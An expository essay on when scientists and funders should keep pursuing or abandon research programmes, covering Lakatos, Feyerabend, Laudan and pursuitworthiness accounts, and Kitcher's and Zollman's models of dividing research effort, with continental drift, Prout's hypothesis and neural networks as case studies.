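Lakatos thought a degenerating programme should be dropped only if a rival explained its successes and went on to predict more. He wanted scientists to protect new programmes from established rivals for a while, because a good new programme may take decades to catch up. The kinetic theory, which explains heat by the motion of molecules, lagged behind its rival until 1905, when it explained Brownian motion, the jiggling of tiny particles in a liquid.

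### When a fact counts as new

This depends on what counts as a new fact. Lakatos at first counted a fact as new if people did not expect it, either because nobody had observed it or because a rival theory ruled it out. For example, Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict that a comet would return, and it did after both men had died.

This definition leaves out some of science's most admired successes. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, yet physicists regard Einstein's explanation of the discrepancy as strong evidence for his theory. In 1973 Lakatos's colleague Elie Zahar proposed that a fact is new for a theory if it played no part in the theory's design. Lakatos accepted the amendment and thought Mercury's orbit met the condition.

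John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes had objected that dates should not matter. The probability of a theory depends on the theory and the evidence, and Bayes' theorem has no term for which came first. This is a good objection to Lakatos's original definition, but Zahar's version can answer it, because a theory often contains numbers that its author may adjust to fit the evidence. A straight line can be drawn through any two points, so fitting two points is no evidence that the relationship is straight. If the line also passes through a third point that nobody used to draw it, that is some evidence, even if someone measured the point years earlier.

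The choice of definition for empirical progress can change the date of a verdict by decades. Copernicus published his sun-centred theory in 1543. It implied that Venus should show phases like the moon's, but astronomers couldn't see them until they had telescopes in the following century. Under the original definition, the theory made no empirical progress for more than sixty years.

Lakatos and Zahar argued in a joint paper that under the new definition it had made progress from the start. Each outer planet appears to move backwards from time to time. In Copernicus's theory this has to happen, because the Earth regularly overtakes the slower planet. If the Earth overtakes a planet every *t* years, the planet's own year, *T*, is given by

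1/*T* = 1 − 1/*t*

Mars appears to go backwards every 2.14 years, so its year must be about 1.88 Earth years. The length of a planet's year, *T*, cannot be negative, so the time between its backward motions, *t*, must be more than one Earth year for every outer planet, and it is. Astronomers had known about the backward motion since antiquity, but earth-centred theories needed specially adjusted circles to reproduce it.

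Zahar's definition is better but harder to apply. Anyone can look up when observers discovered a fact. To find out whether the fact influenced the design of a theory, a historian needs to know how its author worked, and authors often leave no record of that.

### Prout and the weight of chlorine

Lakatos's best example of a programme that survived an apparent refutation comes from chemistry. In an anonymous paper of 1815, the physician William Prout proposed that the atomic weight of every pure element is a whole multiple of hydrogen's, which would make atoms of all kinds compounds of hydrogen atoms. Many elements' weights were close to this, but chlorine's was about 35.5 times hydrogen's, and more careful measurements did not remove the discrepancy.

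The measurement contradicts Prout only with the help of another assumption:

1. Every pure element has a whole-number atomic weight.
2. A carefully prepared sample of chlorine has an atomic weight of 35.5.
3. The sample is a pure element, because it has been through every known chemical purification.

These statements cannot all be true. Prout's critics gave up the whole-number rule. His supporters doubted the purity of the samples and tried to improve the purification methods, which Lakatos says they did repeatedly. In 1860 the chemist Jean Stas lost patience and declared the theory "without foundations", but Jean Marignac replied that imperfect methods might still explain the discrepancies. In 1886 William Crookes suggested that some atomic weights were averages over atoms of different weights. He was right about this, but his theories of how to separate the atoms were wrong.

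Ernest Rutherford's school, and in particular Frederick Soddy, solved the problem after 1910. Atoms of the same element can differ in mass and still behave almost identically in chemical reactions. About three quarters of chlorine atoms have a mass close to 35 and the rest have a mass close to 37, so the average is

(3 × 35 + 37)/4 = 35.5

The false assumption was therefore that the samples were pure, since ordinary chemical purification could not separate these variants, now called isotopes. Soddy compared the exact nineteenth-century measurements to finding the average weight of a collection of bottles, some full and some more or less empty.

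Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, borrowed this case from the philosopher Joseph Agassi to argue that refuting a theory is different from rejecting it, and the case supports him. He later made the stronger claim that there "never was any rational reason to eliminate" Prout's programme. This is defensible by his own standard, because he described no rival that explained the whole-number weights and also predicted more.

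But the case is much weaker evidence that the field should have put more effort into Prout's programme. Lakatos admitted that the solution was a by-product of research in a distant field, and that Prout's supporters never thought of building powerful centrifuges to separate elements. If they had had more money in 1886, they would probably have spent it on more chemical purification, which could not have worked. The vindication is also partial. Atoms do not consist of hydrogen atoms, and a nucleus weighs slightly less than its separate parts, so the lighter isotope of chlorine is about 34.7 times as heavy as hydrogen, not exactly 35.

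Lakatos also tidied up the history by attributing to Prout a plan that Prout never wrote down. Prout denied that there were any discrepancies and said that the atomic weight of chlorine was exactly 36. Lakatos moved these facts to footnotes and acknowledged that a programme's content, as well as its success, is often clear only with hindsight. Reconstructing a plan afterwards is acceptable for a historian who wants to understand the past, but a chemist deciding in 1860 whether to continue could not have consulted a plan that nobody had written.

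### Drift and neural networks, judged at the time

Lakatos's test can help with a decision only if it works with the evidence available at the time. The table applies it to continental drift and neural networks at two dates each.

| | Record so far | Main rival | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Drift, about 1930** | Du Toit had found further matches between South America and Africa | Fixed continents, with isthmuses added to explain the fossils | Keep working on drift, but do not treat it as established |
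| **Drift, 1966** | Ships had found the mirrored magnetic bands that sea-floor spreading predicted | Fixed continents, which had not predicted the bands | Move to drift |
| **Neural networks, 1969** | Little recent progress, and no general way to train hidden layers | Symbolic AI, which was progressing, mostly on other tasks | Staying is reasonable, but so is leaving |
| **Neural networks, 1986** | Backpropagation could train hidden layers on small problems | Symbolic AI, still the larger programme | Work on networks, but do not drop symbolic AI yet |

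In 1930 Lakatos's test would have favoured du Toit and Holmes over the geologists who ridiculed drift. The forces Wegener proposed and the speed he gave for Greenland belonged to the protective belt, so his supporters could replace them without giving up the claim that continents move. The isthmuses are a clear case of degeneration, because they only accommodated fossils that geologists already knew about.

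The traces of ancient ice sheets counted as evidence for continental drift under Zahar's definition. Wegener could choose where the South Pole had been, but the match between the Atlantic coasts largely fixed how he joined South America and Africa. Their glaciated areas could still have ended up far apart. They ended up together, which was some evidence for his theory, though he had more freedom in placing India and Australia.

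Both definitions of a new fact lead to the same conclusion for 1966. Vine, Matthews and Morley knew about the magnetic bands when they proposed their explanation, but not about the mirrored pattern that later confirmed it. In a 1979 paper, the philosopher and historian Henry Frankel used Lakatos's account to explain the history of drift theory, and argued that geologists accepted it once sea-floor spreading had led to confirmed new predictions. The dates fit his argument well, but by then the evidence was strong enough to convince most geologists without philosophy. Lakatos's test supports their decision but would not have let them make it any sooner.

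It is also unclear whether drift in 1966 was the same programme as drift in 1930. If the hard core was only that continents move, the programme recovered. If the core included Wegener's view that continents push through the ocean floor, the programme died and a different one replaced it. Allan accepts most of Lakatos's method but has no way to identify a hard core without choosing the parts that suit the story.

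Lakatos's test needs a further adjustment for neural networks, because engineers build machines more often than they predict facts. The nearest equivalent to a new fact is a task that the machines could not do before. Minsky and Papert's proofs applied to particular designs, which belonged to the protective belt, so they gave no reason to abandon the core idea that networks of simple units can learn. Rosenblatt's list of open problems could serve as the positive heuristic, but by 1969 researchers had made too little progress on it. Someone applying Lakatos's test would therefore have correctly rejected the claim that *Perceptrons* had refuted neural networks, but would not have concluded that work on them should continue.

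Backpropagation did not settle the matter in 1986 either, because it had worked only on small problems by then. A second lull and a recovery followed, so someone who applied the test every five years from 1969 would have changed their advice about three times.

### Feyerabend's time-limit objection

Feyerabend published his objection in "Consolations for the Specialist", an essay in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, which Lakatos and Musgrave (1970) edited. In outline, it runs as follows:

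1. A degenerating programme may recover, and what looks like decline may be the start of a long advance.
2. Lakatos therefore allows scientists to stay with a degenerating programme.
3. But if they may stay for as long as they like, his standards forbid nothing. To give advice, the standards need a time limit.
4. Lakatos argued that it is unwise to reject a new theory at its first failure, because it may improve. The same argument applies to a programme that has reached its time limit, because it may improve the year after.
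5. Any limit is therefore arbitrary, and without one the standards are only "verbal ornaments".

These cases show how hard it would be to choose a time limit. About 20 years passed between the loss of enthusiasm for neural networks in the mid-1960s and their revival in 1986. For continental drift, almost 30 years passed between du Toit's results in 1927 and Runcorn's comparison of the polar paths in 1956. Prout's theory was vindicated more than 50 years after Stas dismissed it. A 15-year limit would have ended all three too soon. A 60-year limit would have preserved them, but it would also have kept physicists working on N-rays until the 1960s and chemists working on polywater until the 2030s.

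Some time limits for abandoning a stalled programme can be better than others, even if any exact limit is arbitrary, as Feyerabend objects. A speed limit of exactly 50 kilometres an hour is arbitrary too, but it is much better than 5 or 500. Someone who knew how often stalled programmes recover after 10, 20 or 50 years, and what resources they need to continue, could choose a sensible limit. The objection succeeds against Lakatos because his method includes neither piece of information.

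Feyerabend called his position anarchism, and his slogan was "anything goes". Farrell (1998), in *Feyerabend's Epistemological Anarchism and Values-Based Rationality*, argues that many critics took this too literally. On his reading, Feyerabend denied only that any rules of rationality are universal and hold at all times, and used the slogan to show where believing in such rules leads. People can still judge a programme well by looking at the particular case. This view is more plausible than the popular version, and a funder who holds it can still set a time limit for one project, if willing to revise it.

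### Lakatos's reply

Lakatos replied that Feyerabend had confused judging a programme with telling people what to do. In his view, a scientist may reasonably stay with a degenerating programme even after a rival has overtaken it, as long as they do not deny its poor record. He wrote that it is "perfectly rational to play a risky game" but irrational to deceive oneself about the risk.

The philosopher Ian Hacking took Lakatos's method to be entirely backward-looking. He thought a historian could use it to explain why one programme did better than another, but nobody could use it to forecast which would do better next. Much of what Lakatos wrote supports this reading. In a paper first published in 1971, he said that modern methodologies contain only rules for appraising theories that already exist, and that people can be wise only after the event. If that were his whole view, Feyerabend's objection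 would not apply, but the method would also be no help in deciding when to abandon a programme.

Lakatos did not hold this position consistently. In a paper published a year earlier, he had written that rejecting a programme means "the decision to cease working on it", which is a decision about the future. Immediately after his reply to Feyerabend, he added that scientists who stay with a degenerating programme can mostly do so only in private. He said that journal editors should refuse their papers and research foundations should refuse them money.

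Motterlini introduces *For and Against Method*, a collection of Lakatos's and Feyerabend's lectures and letters, with an invented dialogue between the two men. The fictional Feyerabend complains that Lakatos gives scientists complete freedom and then asks institutions to take it away. He also borrows Musgrave's joke about a cookbook author who explains how to make a pizza, then says that readers may cook whatever they like as long as they keep a record.

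The complaint that Lakatos's methodology can't say when to abandon a programme is mostly fair. He refused to tell scientists when to leave one, but a foundation that follows his advice still has to decide when to stop paying them, and he gave foundations no time limit either. If foundations must refuse money as soon as a programme degenerates, they will be following a harsher rule than the one he rejected for individual scientists.

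How much this matters depends on the cost of the work. Studying how to train hidden layers was cheap, so permission to continue was useful to Amari and Werbos. Geologists needed ships to survey the magnetism of the sea floor, so they could not have done it in private. When research is expensive, refusing to fund it ends the programme, whether or not its supporters are free to believe in it.

Lakatos's advice to editors is easier to defend. He expected papers from a degenerating programme to contain mostly restatements of its position or verbal adjustments to explain away bad results. An editor can reject such papers for their content and still publish one from the same programme that makes a new, testable prediction. This requires no time limit, because the editor judges the paper rather than the programme's age or record. Morley's paper on the magnetic bands would have passed because it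 proposed a test. But if editors refused everything from programmes with a poor record, readers might never learn that one had started to recover, and the public record that Lakatos cared about would be wrong.

Foundations cannot follow the same rule as easily, because they have to pay before there are results. They could still ask applicants what new fact the work might reveal and how to check it. Lakatos admitted that such decisions would require common sense and could be controversial, and he wanted people to be able to appeal them.

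### Advice to individuals and to communities

Musgrave offered a way to get some advice out of the method by separating what an individual scientist should do from what the scientific community should do. An individual may have good reasons to choose a programme with a poor record, such as a new, untried idea or skills that would be useless elsewhere. But the community can still put most of its people and money into the programmes that are making progress. The Lakatos character in Motterlini's dialogue gives the same advice, and points out that "most" does not mean "all".

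Musgrave's distinction considerably weakens Feyerabend's objection. A community that divides its resources does not need a date by which everyone must stop. It can reduce a programme's share as its record worsens and increase it again if the record improves. American AI researchers could have done this with neural networks in 1969. But the distinction does not determine how many people should stay on the weaker programme, and a community that leaves nobody on it has in effect imposed a time limit.

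The advice also assumes that programmes that have done well will tend to keep doing well. Lakatos recognised that he needed some such assumption. Karl Popper denied that past success makes future success more likely, and Lakatos had asked him to allow a "whiff" of reasoning from one to the other, because otherwise science would be only a game. A critic later said that Lakatos's assumption amounted to much more than a whiff.

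The assumption is plausible and testable. Motterlini's Lakatos claims that in the history of physics, nobody who stayed with a badly degenerating programme when a progressive rival was available ever revived it. The idea of atoms did return after long periods of neglect, but he regards this as a general idea entering a new programme, not as the recovery of an old one. Whether this distinction is fair again depends on how one identifies a programme's hard core.

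Even if the claim is true of physics, it is weaker evidence than it seems, because a losing programme has no chance to recover once physicists and their funders desert it. Outside physics, at least one programme is a likely exception. Few researchers worked on neural networks in the 1970s, but the programme they were developing later overtook symbolic AI.

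## Ideas worth pursuing before they are worth believing

A scientist in 1975 could have doubted that neural networks would ever work well and still have had good reason to study them, because the work required few resources and success would have been valuable. Lakatos thought such a gamble could be rational but did not explain what makes one gamble better than another. Other philosophers have tried to explain this by setting separate standards for believing an idea and for working on it.

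### Laudan on acceptance and pursuit

In 1977 the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory (treating it as if it were true) from pursuing it (developing it, testing it and applying it to new problems). Scientists can do either without the other, and some have pursued two theories that contradict each other.

Laudan proposed that scientists should accept the theory that best solves important problems overall, but can choose which theory to pursue by how quickly each has been improving. He held that it is always rational to pursue a line of research that is progressing faster than its rivals, even if its overall record is worse. Suppose an old theory has solved 100 problems and solves one more each year, while a new one has solved ten, all in the past two years. Scientists should still accept the old theory, but they have good reason to work on the new one.

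Galileo's physics was worth pursuing before it was worth believing. At first it explained less than Aristotle's, but it soon solved several problems that Aristotle's followers could not. John Dalton's atomic theory also had serious difficulties, yet it predicted that elements combine in fixed proportions and simple multiples of them. For example, a given weight of carbon can combine with either of two weights of oxygen, one twice the other.

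Laudan's measure is unreliable for ideas that few people work on. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, give the example of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Physicists made rapid progress with it for about a decade after 1915, then largely neglected it until it revived in the mid-1950s. Its slow progress during the neglect is poor evidence that it lacked promise, since most physicists were working on other subjects.

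This example doesn't refute Laudan, because he offered fast progress as a sufficient reason to pursue a theory, not a necessary one, as the philosopher Šešelja notes in *Epistemic Evaluation in the Context of Pursuit and in the Argumentative Approach*. She objects instead that only one line of research can be the fastest at any time, though several may deserve work. His rule also helps little with a dropped idea, which can hardly progress quickly when almost nobody is working on it. Counting results per researcher would be fairer. If two people produce one good result a year and a hundred people produce twenty, the small group produces more than twice as many per person, although it may only be solving the easy problems first.

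### Peirce's economy of research

Charles Sanders Peirce, an American philosopher who died in 1914, treated the choice of what to work on as an economic problem. In a passage that Duerr and Fischer quote, he wrote that hypotheses arrive in "an overwhelming flood", while checking each one is "so very costly in time, energy, and money". He used the term "economy of research" for the study of how to use these resources well.

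The most probable hypothesis isn't always the one to test first, because it may take more time or money to test than the others. Suppose an engineer has two possible explanations for a fault, and at most one is right. The first has a 40 per cent chance of being right and takes 26 weeks to test. The second has a 10 per cent chance and takes one week. Starting with the likelier explanation takes 26.6 weeks on average, because the engineer also has to run the one-week test in 60 per cent of cases. Starting with the quicker test takes 24.4 weeks on average, because the engineer also has to run the 26-week test in 90 per cent of cases.

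Some research is worth doing even if the idea behind it is wrong. From the 1980s until the Higgs boson was discovered in 2012, physicists expected to learn something important from the Large Hadron Collider whether or not they found the particle. Minsky and Papert's question about networks with several layers was partly like this, since a proof that such networks could not learn would also have been valuable. But Widrow's group tried for years to find a learning rule without success, and this did not prove whether such networks could learn.

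### Whether drift was worth pursuing

In 2012 Šešelja and her colleague Erik Weber argued that continental drift was worth pursuing in the 1920s and 1930s and that denying this was irrational, although geologists were right not to accept the theory as established. Their criteria are deliberately strict. A theory that meets all of them is certainly worth pursuing, but one that fails some may be too.

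| Criterion | What the theory needs | How drift did |
|---|---|---|
| **Significant explanations** | It explains important facts that its rivals explain badly or not at all | It explained why similar snails lived on both sides of an ocean, though they were unlikely to have crossed even a land bridge |
| **Unity** | Its core is at least as unified as its main rival's, or it has a plan for making it so | One hypothesis covered the fossils, rocks and climates, while its rivals needed extra ones |
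| **Links to other sciences** | It has at least as many as its main rival, or a plan for finding them | It fitted isostasy, which ruled out sinking continents |
| **A plan** | It offers a way to tackle each of its major problems | Wegener had at least a provisional answer to each |
| **Growth** | Its explanations or its plan keep improving | Du Toit found new evidence and Holmes proposed a better mechanism |

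The plan is the most debatable of these. Wegener's critics asked how a continent could push through the ocean floor. He estimated that the ocean crust was at most 5 kilometres thick, far thinner than the continents, so a continent would move mainly through the softer layer beneath. Scandinavia's rise since its ice sheet melted was evidence that this layer could flow. Jeffreys objected that earthquake waves showed the Earth's interior to be rigid. Daly replied that glass can be rigid and still flow, an argument much like Wegener's comparison with sealing wax. Wegener's weakest answer concerned apparent glacial deposits near Boston, which his reconstruction put in the tropics. He suggested that they had some other origin.

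An answer only has to point to something that geologists could investigate. Šešelja even gives Wegener credit for his two forces, because geologists could check whether they were strong enough. This is reasonable for a new theory, but the forces should have stopped counting in its favor once Jeffreys calculated that they were too weak. After that, drift needed a new proposed mechanism, and Holmes supplied one.

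The evidence for growth is better. The American geologist Frederick Wright treated the similarity between South Africa and South America as a prediction of drift and proposed sending du Toit to check it. Du Toit found that some rocks on the two facing coasts resembled each other more than they resembled nearby rocks on their own continents, and he concluded that the coasts had once been no more than 400 to 800 kilometres apart. The Dutch geophysicist Felix Vening Meinesz then measured gravity at sea, and his results counted against the version of isostasy that many American opponents of drift preferred. In 1936 one of those opponents, William Bowie, wrote that Wegener's hypothesis was "something that should be looked into".

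Šešelja and Weber's conclusion is persuasive, partly because it agrees with what many geologists thought at the time. Holmes called his version only a "working hypothesis of unusual promise". American geologists prided themselves on comparing several working hypotheses, so by their own standards they should have included drift among them.

The conclusion applies to geology as a whole and doesn't imply that every geologist should have worked on drift. In *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit*, Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer argue that a claim that something is worth pursuing must specify who would pursue it and for what goals. A specialist in American fossils could reasonably have left drift to du Toit in 1930. Willis had much less excuse for calling it a fairy tale, because he was discouraging others from working on it.

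### Weighing an idea's virtues against its costs

Šešelja and Weber's criteria leave out the effort of pursuing an idea. Duerr and Fischer, following Peirce, weigh the mental effort of working on an idea against the prospect that it will turn out to have the virtues of a good theory, such as accuracy, consistency and the ability to explain many different facts. An idea takes less effort if it is simple, resembles a problem that scientists have already solved, or comes with a clear plan.

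They have no formula for combining these virtues. A competent and impartial judge ranks them, compares the ranking with scientific achievements that seem exemplary and with more general views about science, and adjusts all three until they agree. Two careful judges can still reach different conclusions.

This is a sensible description of how a good referee thinks, but the paper leaves financial cost for later work. By its measure, a survey of the ocean floor might count as no more demanding than a difficult calculation. The difference in financial cost could be decisive for a funder.

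### Support that changes over time

A judgement of promise can also go out of date, as the rejection of Polanyi's theory did. Penn and Bauer (2025), in *Judging the Worth of Pursuing*, propose that funders replace one-off verdicts with "dynamic trajectories of support", which rise and fall as a project develops. They judge a project by how well it responds to new observations, to other models under development and to changes in how people use its results. They consider it still viable if it responds well to well-established practices, and promising if it responds well to practices likely to become established.

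They compare, for example, Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy with modern pseudoscience that also puts the Earth at the centre. Both have the same false core, so the difference must lie in how their supporters deal with evidence. For continental drift, this approach would have suggested modest support after Wegener's book, more after du Toit's report in 1927, and much more after the polar paths of 1956.

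Penn and Bauer want philosophers of science who understand the project to work alongside its researchers and make these assessments. That would be expensive for a small project, and a scientist from a neighbouring field might do the job just as well. Their approach also works only while somebody is still employed to work on the idea. Once a project has no staff, nobody can respond to anything that comes up, so its record will look equally poor whether the idea is good or bad.

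### Preparing for different futures

In *Pursuitworthiness in the scheme of futures*, Virmajoki (2023) argues that research is worth pursuing only in relation to a goal or a possible future. Šešelja and Christian Straßer, for example, justify work on alternative theories partly on the grounds that scientists will need a developed alternative if the accepted theory runs into a crisis. Virmajoki points out that if no crisis comes, the money spent on alternatives for that purpose will have been wasted.

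Virmajoki proposes drawing up a varied set of scenarios for the future of science, including some that challenge conventional expectations, and then checking which of them each criterion would prepare scientists for. A criterion that favours backup theories does well if there is a crisis, but it offers no guidance if the accepted theory survives and each new discovery takes more resources than the last.

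The exercise could expose assumptions that a funder had not noticed. But Virmajoki sets aside how likely the scenarios are, which a funder can't do. Almost any idea would be useful in some imaginable future, so without probabilities a funder could use the scenarios to justify supporting almost any idea.

### Whether the criteria exclude enough

Standards for pursuit ought to let in some false ideas, since nobody yet knows which ones are false. Critics can still object that all these accounts let in too many. Polywater would probably have passed most of Šešelja and Weber's criteria in 1969, because the polymer theory accounted for its puzzling infrared absorption and the next step was obviously to purify and analyse it. By 1973 it would have failed the requirement for growth.

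Insincere dissent is harder to deal with. The philosopher Miriam Solomon defends disagreement among scientists in *Social Empiricism*. *The Devil is in the (historical) details* criticises the book for ignoring how people have used dissent as a political tool, for instance to challenge the evidence that tobacco causes cancer. A claim made only to create doubt should eventually fail for lack of growth, but its backers may only want a few years' delay.

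Duerr and Fischer suggest either setting a minimum standard or ranking the ideas that deserve work. Their own examples of the account's power to criticize are not very reassuring, because both are defenses of neglected alternatives to successful physics and neither includes a recommendation to stop anything. Cost also complicates ranking. Šešelja and colleagues note that if one of the two most promising projects would use up the whole budget, a funder may do better to support the other one and a cheaper third choice.

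### Disagreement and hindsight

Advocates and critics can apply the same criteria and reach opposite results. Rachel Laudan, a historian of geology, wrote that continental drift "stood still, or even regressed between 1930 and 1955". Šešelja disagrees about the 1930s. They may partly disagree about what to count, because Šešelja's evidence for growth in that decade includes gravity measurements that Bowie had promoted to test isostasy, not drift. Šešelja also says she deliberately left open what counts as a scientific explanation or a unified core of hypotheses, so two people could read the criteria differently.

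Judging theories by their simplicity causes similar trouble. Copernicus's system explained the general pattern of the planets' motions more simply than Ptolemy's did, but it was no simpler for calculating their positions. Lichtenstein (2021) argues in *(Mis)Understanding scientific disagreement* that many disputes about which theory is more successful are really about which will do better later, or which addresses the more important questions. If so, more data on present performance won't settle them. It would help more for each side to state what it expects the idea to achieve and by when.

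Philosophers also mostly test their criteria on cases whose outcome they know. Galileo, Dalton and Wegener all turned out to be at least partly right. Duerr and Fischer expect judges to choose exemplary achievements such as relativity and the modern theory of evolution. A ranking of virtues that fits these successes may fit many forgotten failures equally well. Exceptions include the philosopher Hasok Chang's defence of phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning materials. But phlogiston never returned, so its history cannot confirm that more work would have produced useful results.

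Even though continental drift was vindicated, there is still a dispute about whether better evidence is enough to explain why geologists accepted it (Pellegrini, 2023, *We are All Rationalists, but it is not Enough*).

A fairer test would use obscure ideas. Specialists could score 100 dropped ideas using only the documents available when each was dropped, without knowing what happened next. If high-scoring ideas later succeeded no more often than the rest, the criteria would be of little use to a funder.

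### Questions to ask before ending support

Until someone runs such a test, the criteria are more useful as questions than as a scoring system. A funder who is thinking of ending support for an idea could ask:

1. Is the idea probably false, or is further work on it just not worth the cost? The funder should record which, because a fall in costs would undermine only the second reason.
2. What important fact does the idea explain, or what task does it make possible, that its rivals do not?
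3. Is there a specific next step for each major objection, and how much would it cost? "More research" is not a specific step.
4. Has progress slowed because the idea is failing, or because few people are still working on it?
5. Would a negative result teach the field anything?
6. In what circumstances would the funder regret stopping, how likely are they, and could anyone restart the work in time?
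7. If a competent supporter and a competent critic scored the idea separately, would they disagree about the facts or about which virtues matter most?
8. Could the funder reduce support instead, and say in advance what result would justify increasing it again?

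## Models of how much effort an unpopular idea should get

A scientist can have good reason to work on an idea without believing it, but that doesn't settle how many scientists should. Philosophers and mathematicians have built simple models of this problem. Whether keeping people on an unpopular idea helps the community or wastes their effort depends on the model.

### Kitcher's argument for dividing the work

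In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists choosing between the phlogiston theory of burning and Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry. The evidence favours phlogiston by 51 to 49 until noon one day, when an experiment reverses the figures. If every chemist works on the better-supported theory, they all switch at once. Each chemist's choice is reasonable, but at any given time nobody is developing a theory that has a 49 per cent chance of being true.

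Chemists could believe one theory and work on the other, but Kitcher argues that someone who only wants true beliefs for themselves has no reason to spend years on a theory that is probably false. Working on it makes sense for someone who wants the whole community to reach the truth. Kitcher thought geology was better off because du Toit kept working on continental drift, even if the objections from physics made du Toit's own choice look irrational.

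Kitcher's main model is about choosing between methods. A group of chemists wants to find the structure of a molecule, either by taking X-ray photographs or by guessing and building models. X-rays are more likely to work. But if every chemist chooses X-rays for that reason, the group will never find the structure in cases where only model-building could have succeeded.

Suppose there are 20 chemists and at most one method can succeed. With *n* people on X-rays and *m* on models, the chances of success are

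X-rays: 0.6(1 − 0.8ⁿ)

Models: 0.2(1 − 0.8ᵐ)

The 0.6 and 0.2 are the two methods' chances of success with unlimited staff. Each person who joins a method closes a fifth of the remaining gap between its current chance and that maximum, so early recruits add more than late ones. Because the two methods cannot both succeed, the community's chance of success is the sum of their chances.

| People on X-rays | People on models | X-rays succeed | Models succeed | Either succeeds |
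|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 59.3% | 0% | 59.3% |
| 18 | 2 | 58.9% | 7.2% | 66.1% |
| 12 | 8 | 55.9% | 16.6% | 72.5% |
| 10 | 10 | 53.6% | 17.9% | 71.4% |

The twentieth person working on X-rays adds less than 0.2 percentage points, but the same person would add 4 points as the first model-builder. Moving more people from X-rays to model-building keeps helping until 12 work on X-rays and 8 build models.

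In Kitcher's general formula, the difference in size between the two teams is ln(*p*₁/*p*₂)/*k*, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the ceilings and *k* measures how quickly the methods respond to extra people. Here *k* is −ln 0.8, or about 0.223, so the X-ray team should have about five more people. The difference doesn't depend on the size of the community, so with 100 chemists the formula gives a split of 52 and 48. But with so many people, both methods are close to their ceilings, and a split of 80 and 20 would do almost as well.

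### When a split does not pay

The result changes if model-building needs a minimum team, below which it has no chance at all, or if its ceiling is very low.

| Minimum team for models | Ceiling for models | Best split (X-rays–models) | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 12–8 | 72.5% |
| 10 people | 20% | 10–10 | 71.4% |
| 16 people | 20% | 20–0 | 59.3% |
| None | 2% | 18–2 | 59.6% |
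| None | 0.5% | 20–0 | 59.3% |

If model-building needs ten people, assigning two is worse than assigning none, because they achieve nothing and the X-ray team loses their help. In that case, a small group can be useful only by keeping the method alive until more people join. If the ceiling is 2 per cent, two people are worth having but raise the community's chance of success by only 0.3 percentage points, so a funder could reasonably choose not to fund them.

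Kitcher also modelled the choice between two theories, one of which is true. Suppose the leading theory has probability *q*. If everyone works on it, the community gains *U* if it is true and loses *U* if it is false, so the expected gain is (2*q* − 1)*U*. If the community divides between the theories, it gains a smaller amount, *S*, if the true theory overcomes its current problems and settles the dispute, which has probability *r*. Dividing is better when *rS* is greater than (2*q* − 1)*U*. For example, if *r* is 0.5 and *S* is 60 per cent of *U*, dividing is better only when *q* is below 0.65. The model therefore supports working on both theories when they are evenly matched, but gives little support to working on a theory that most of the evidence counts against.

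Kitcher acknowledged that he had left out differences in talent and interest, and the possibility that both methods succeed. If the two methods in the example succeed or fail independently, and a second success adds nothing, the best split becomes 14 and 6 and the chance of success falls to 64 per cent. He also assumes that the chemists know the ceilings, which real scientists have to guess, and that they recognise a correct answer when they find one. Early neural network researchers could not be sure that a general method for training hidden layers existed.

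### How credit spreads people out

Scientists mostly choose their own projects, so a good split of effort has to arise without anyone imposing it. Kitcher suggests that ambition can help. Suppose the chemists care only about winning a prize for the structure, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it.

If all 20 chemists work on X-rays, each has a 2.97 per cent chance of the prize. The first to switch to models raises their own chance to 4 per cent, and the second raises theirs from 3.11 to 3.6 per cent. A third would lower theirs from 3.27 to 3.25 per cent, so a selfish chemist stays on X-rays. The community settles with 18 on X-rays and 2 on models, which gives it a 66 per cent chance of success. That is about half the possible improvement over having everyone on X-rays. A third switch would have raised the community's chance to 68 per cent.

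This is harder when an approach needs a minimum number of people. If model-building needs three, nobody moves to it alone, because a lone model-builder cannot win. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole group. Three people who move together each have a 3.25 per cent chance of winning, compared with 2.97 per cent if they stay.

Michael Strevens, another philosopher, applied similar reasoning to the priority rule, by which the first person to make a discovery gets nearly all the credit. *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) treats the rule as a way of allocating people among research programmes to benefit society. Because runners-up get little, a newcomer has a reason to avoid a crowded programme and try a promising one with fewer competitors. The rule suits problems where a second success adds little, such as finding a molecular structure. It suits drug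 development less well, because a second drug for the same disease may help patients who cannot take the first.

In *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), Strevens considered how the rule might fail to spread scientists well across projects. Other philosophers have pointed to gaps in his argument. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that the rule discourages scientists from repeating one another's experiments, since whoever repeats an experiment comes second. A mistaken negative result that led scientists to drop an idea may therefore go unchecked. Rubin and Schneider (2020), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, consider how news of a discovery spreads. Scientists who expect to lose credit, as Morley lost it for the magnetic stripes, have less reason to take up an unpopular idea.

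A funder could adjust the rewards. Kleinberg and Oren show in *Mechanisms for (Mis)allocating Scientific Credit* that a community can produce more when some questions bring more credit than they seem to deserve. In the example, a prize 2.2 times as large for a success by model-building would attract all eight people. But a funder would need to know the ceilings to choose that figure, and too large a prize would draw too many people away from X-rays.

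### Zollman's networks

Kitcher's chemists all know the same facts. The philosopher Kevin Zollman instead asked how scientists' beliefs change as they hear about one another's results. In his 2007 model, doctors choose between an old treatment, A, which is known to work half the time, and a new one, B. B is slightly better, working 50.1 per cent of the time, but the doctors know only that its success rate is either 50.1 or 49.9 per cent.

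1. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief that B is better.
2. Doctors who think B is probably better use it on 1,000 patients, and the others use A.
3. Each doctor sees their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to, and updates their belief by Bayes' theorem.
4. They choose again, and repeat until everyone has settled on the same treatment.

Doctors who use treatment A learn nothing about treatment B. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 52 per cent chance that B is better, then sees 1,480 successes in 3,000 uses of it. The doctor's estimate falls to 48 per cent, and the doctor switches to A. Even if B is better, a result that poor happens about one time in five. If every doctor switches, nobody collects more data on B, and the mistake is never corrected.

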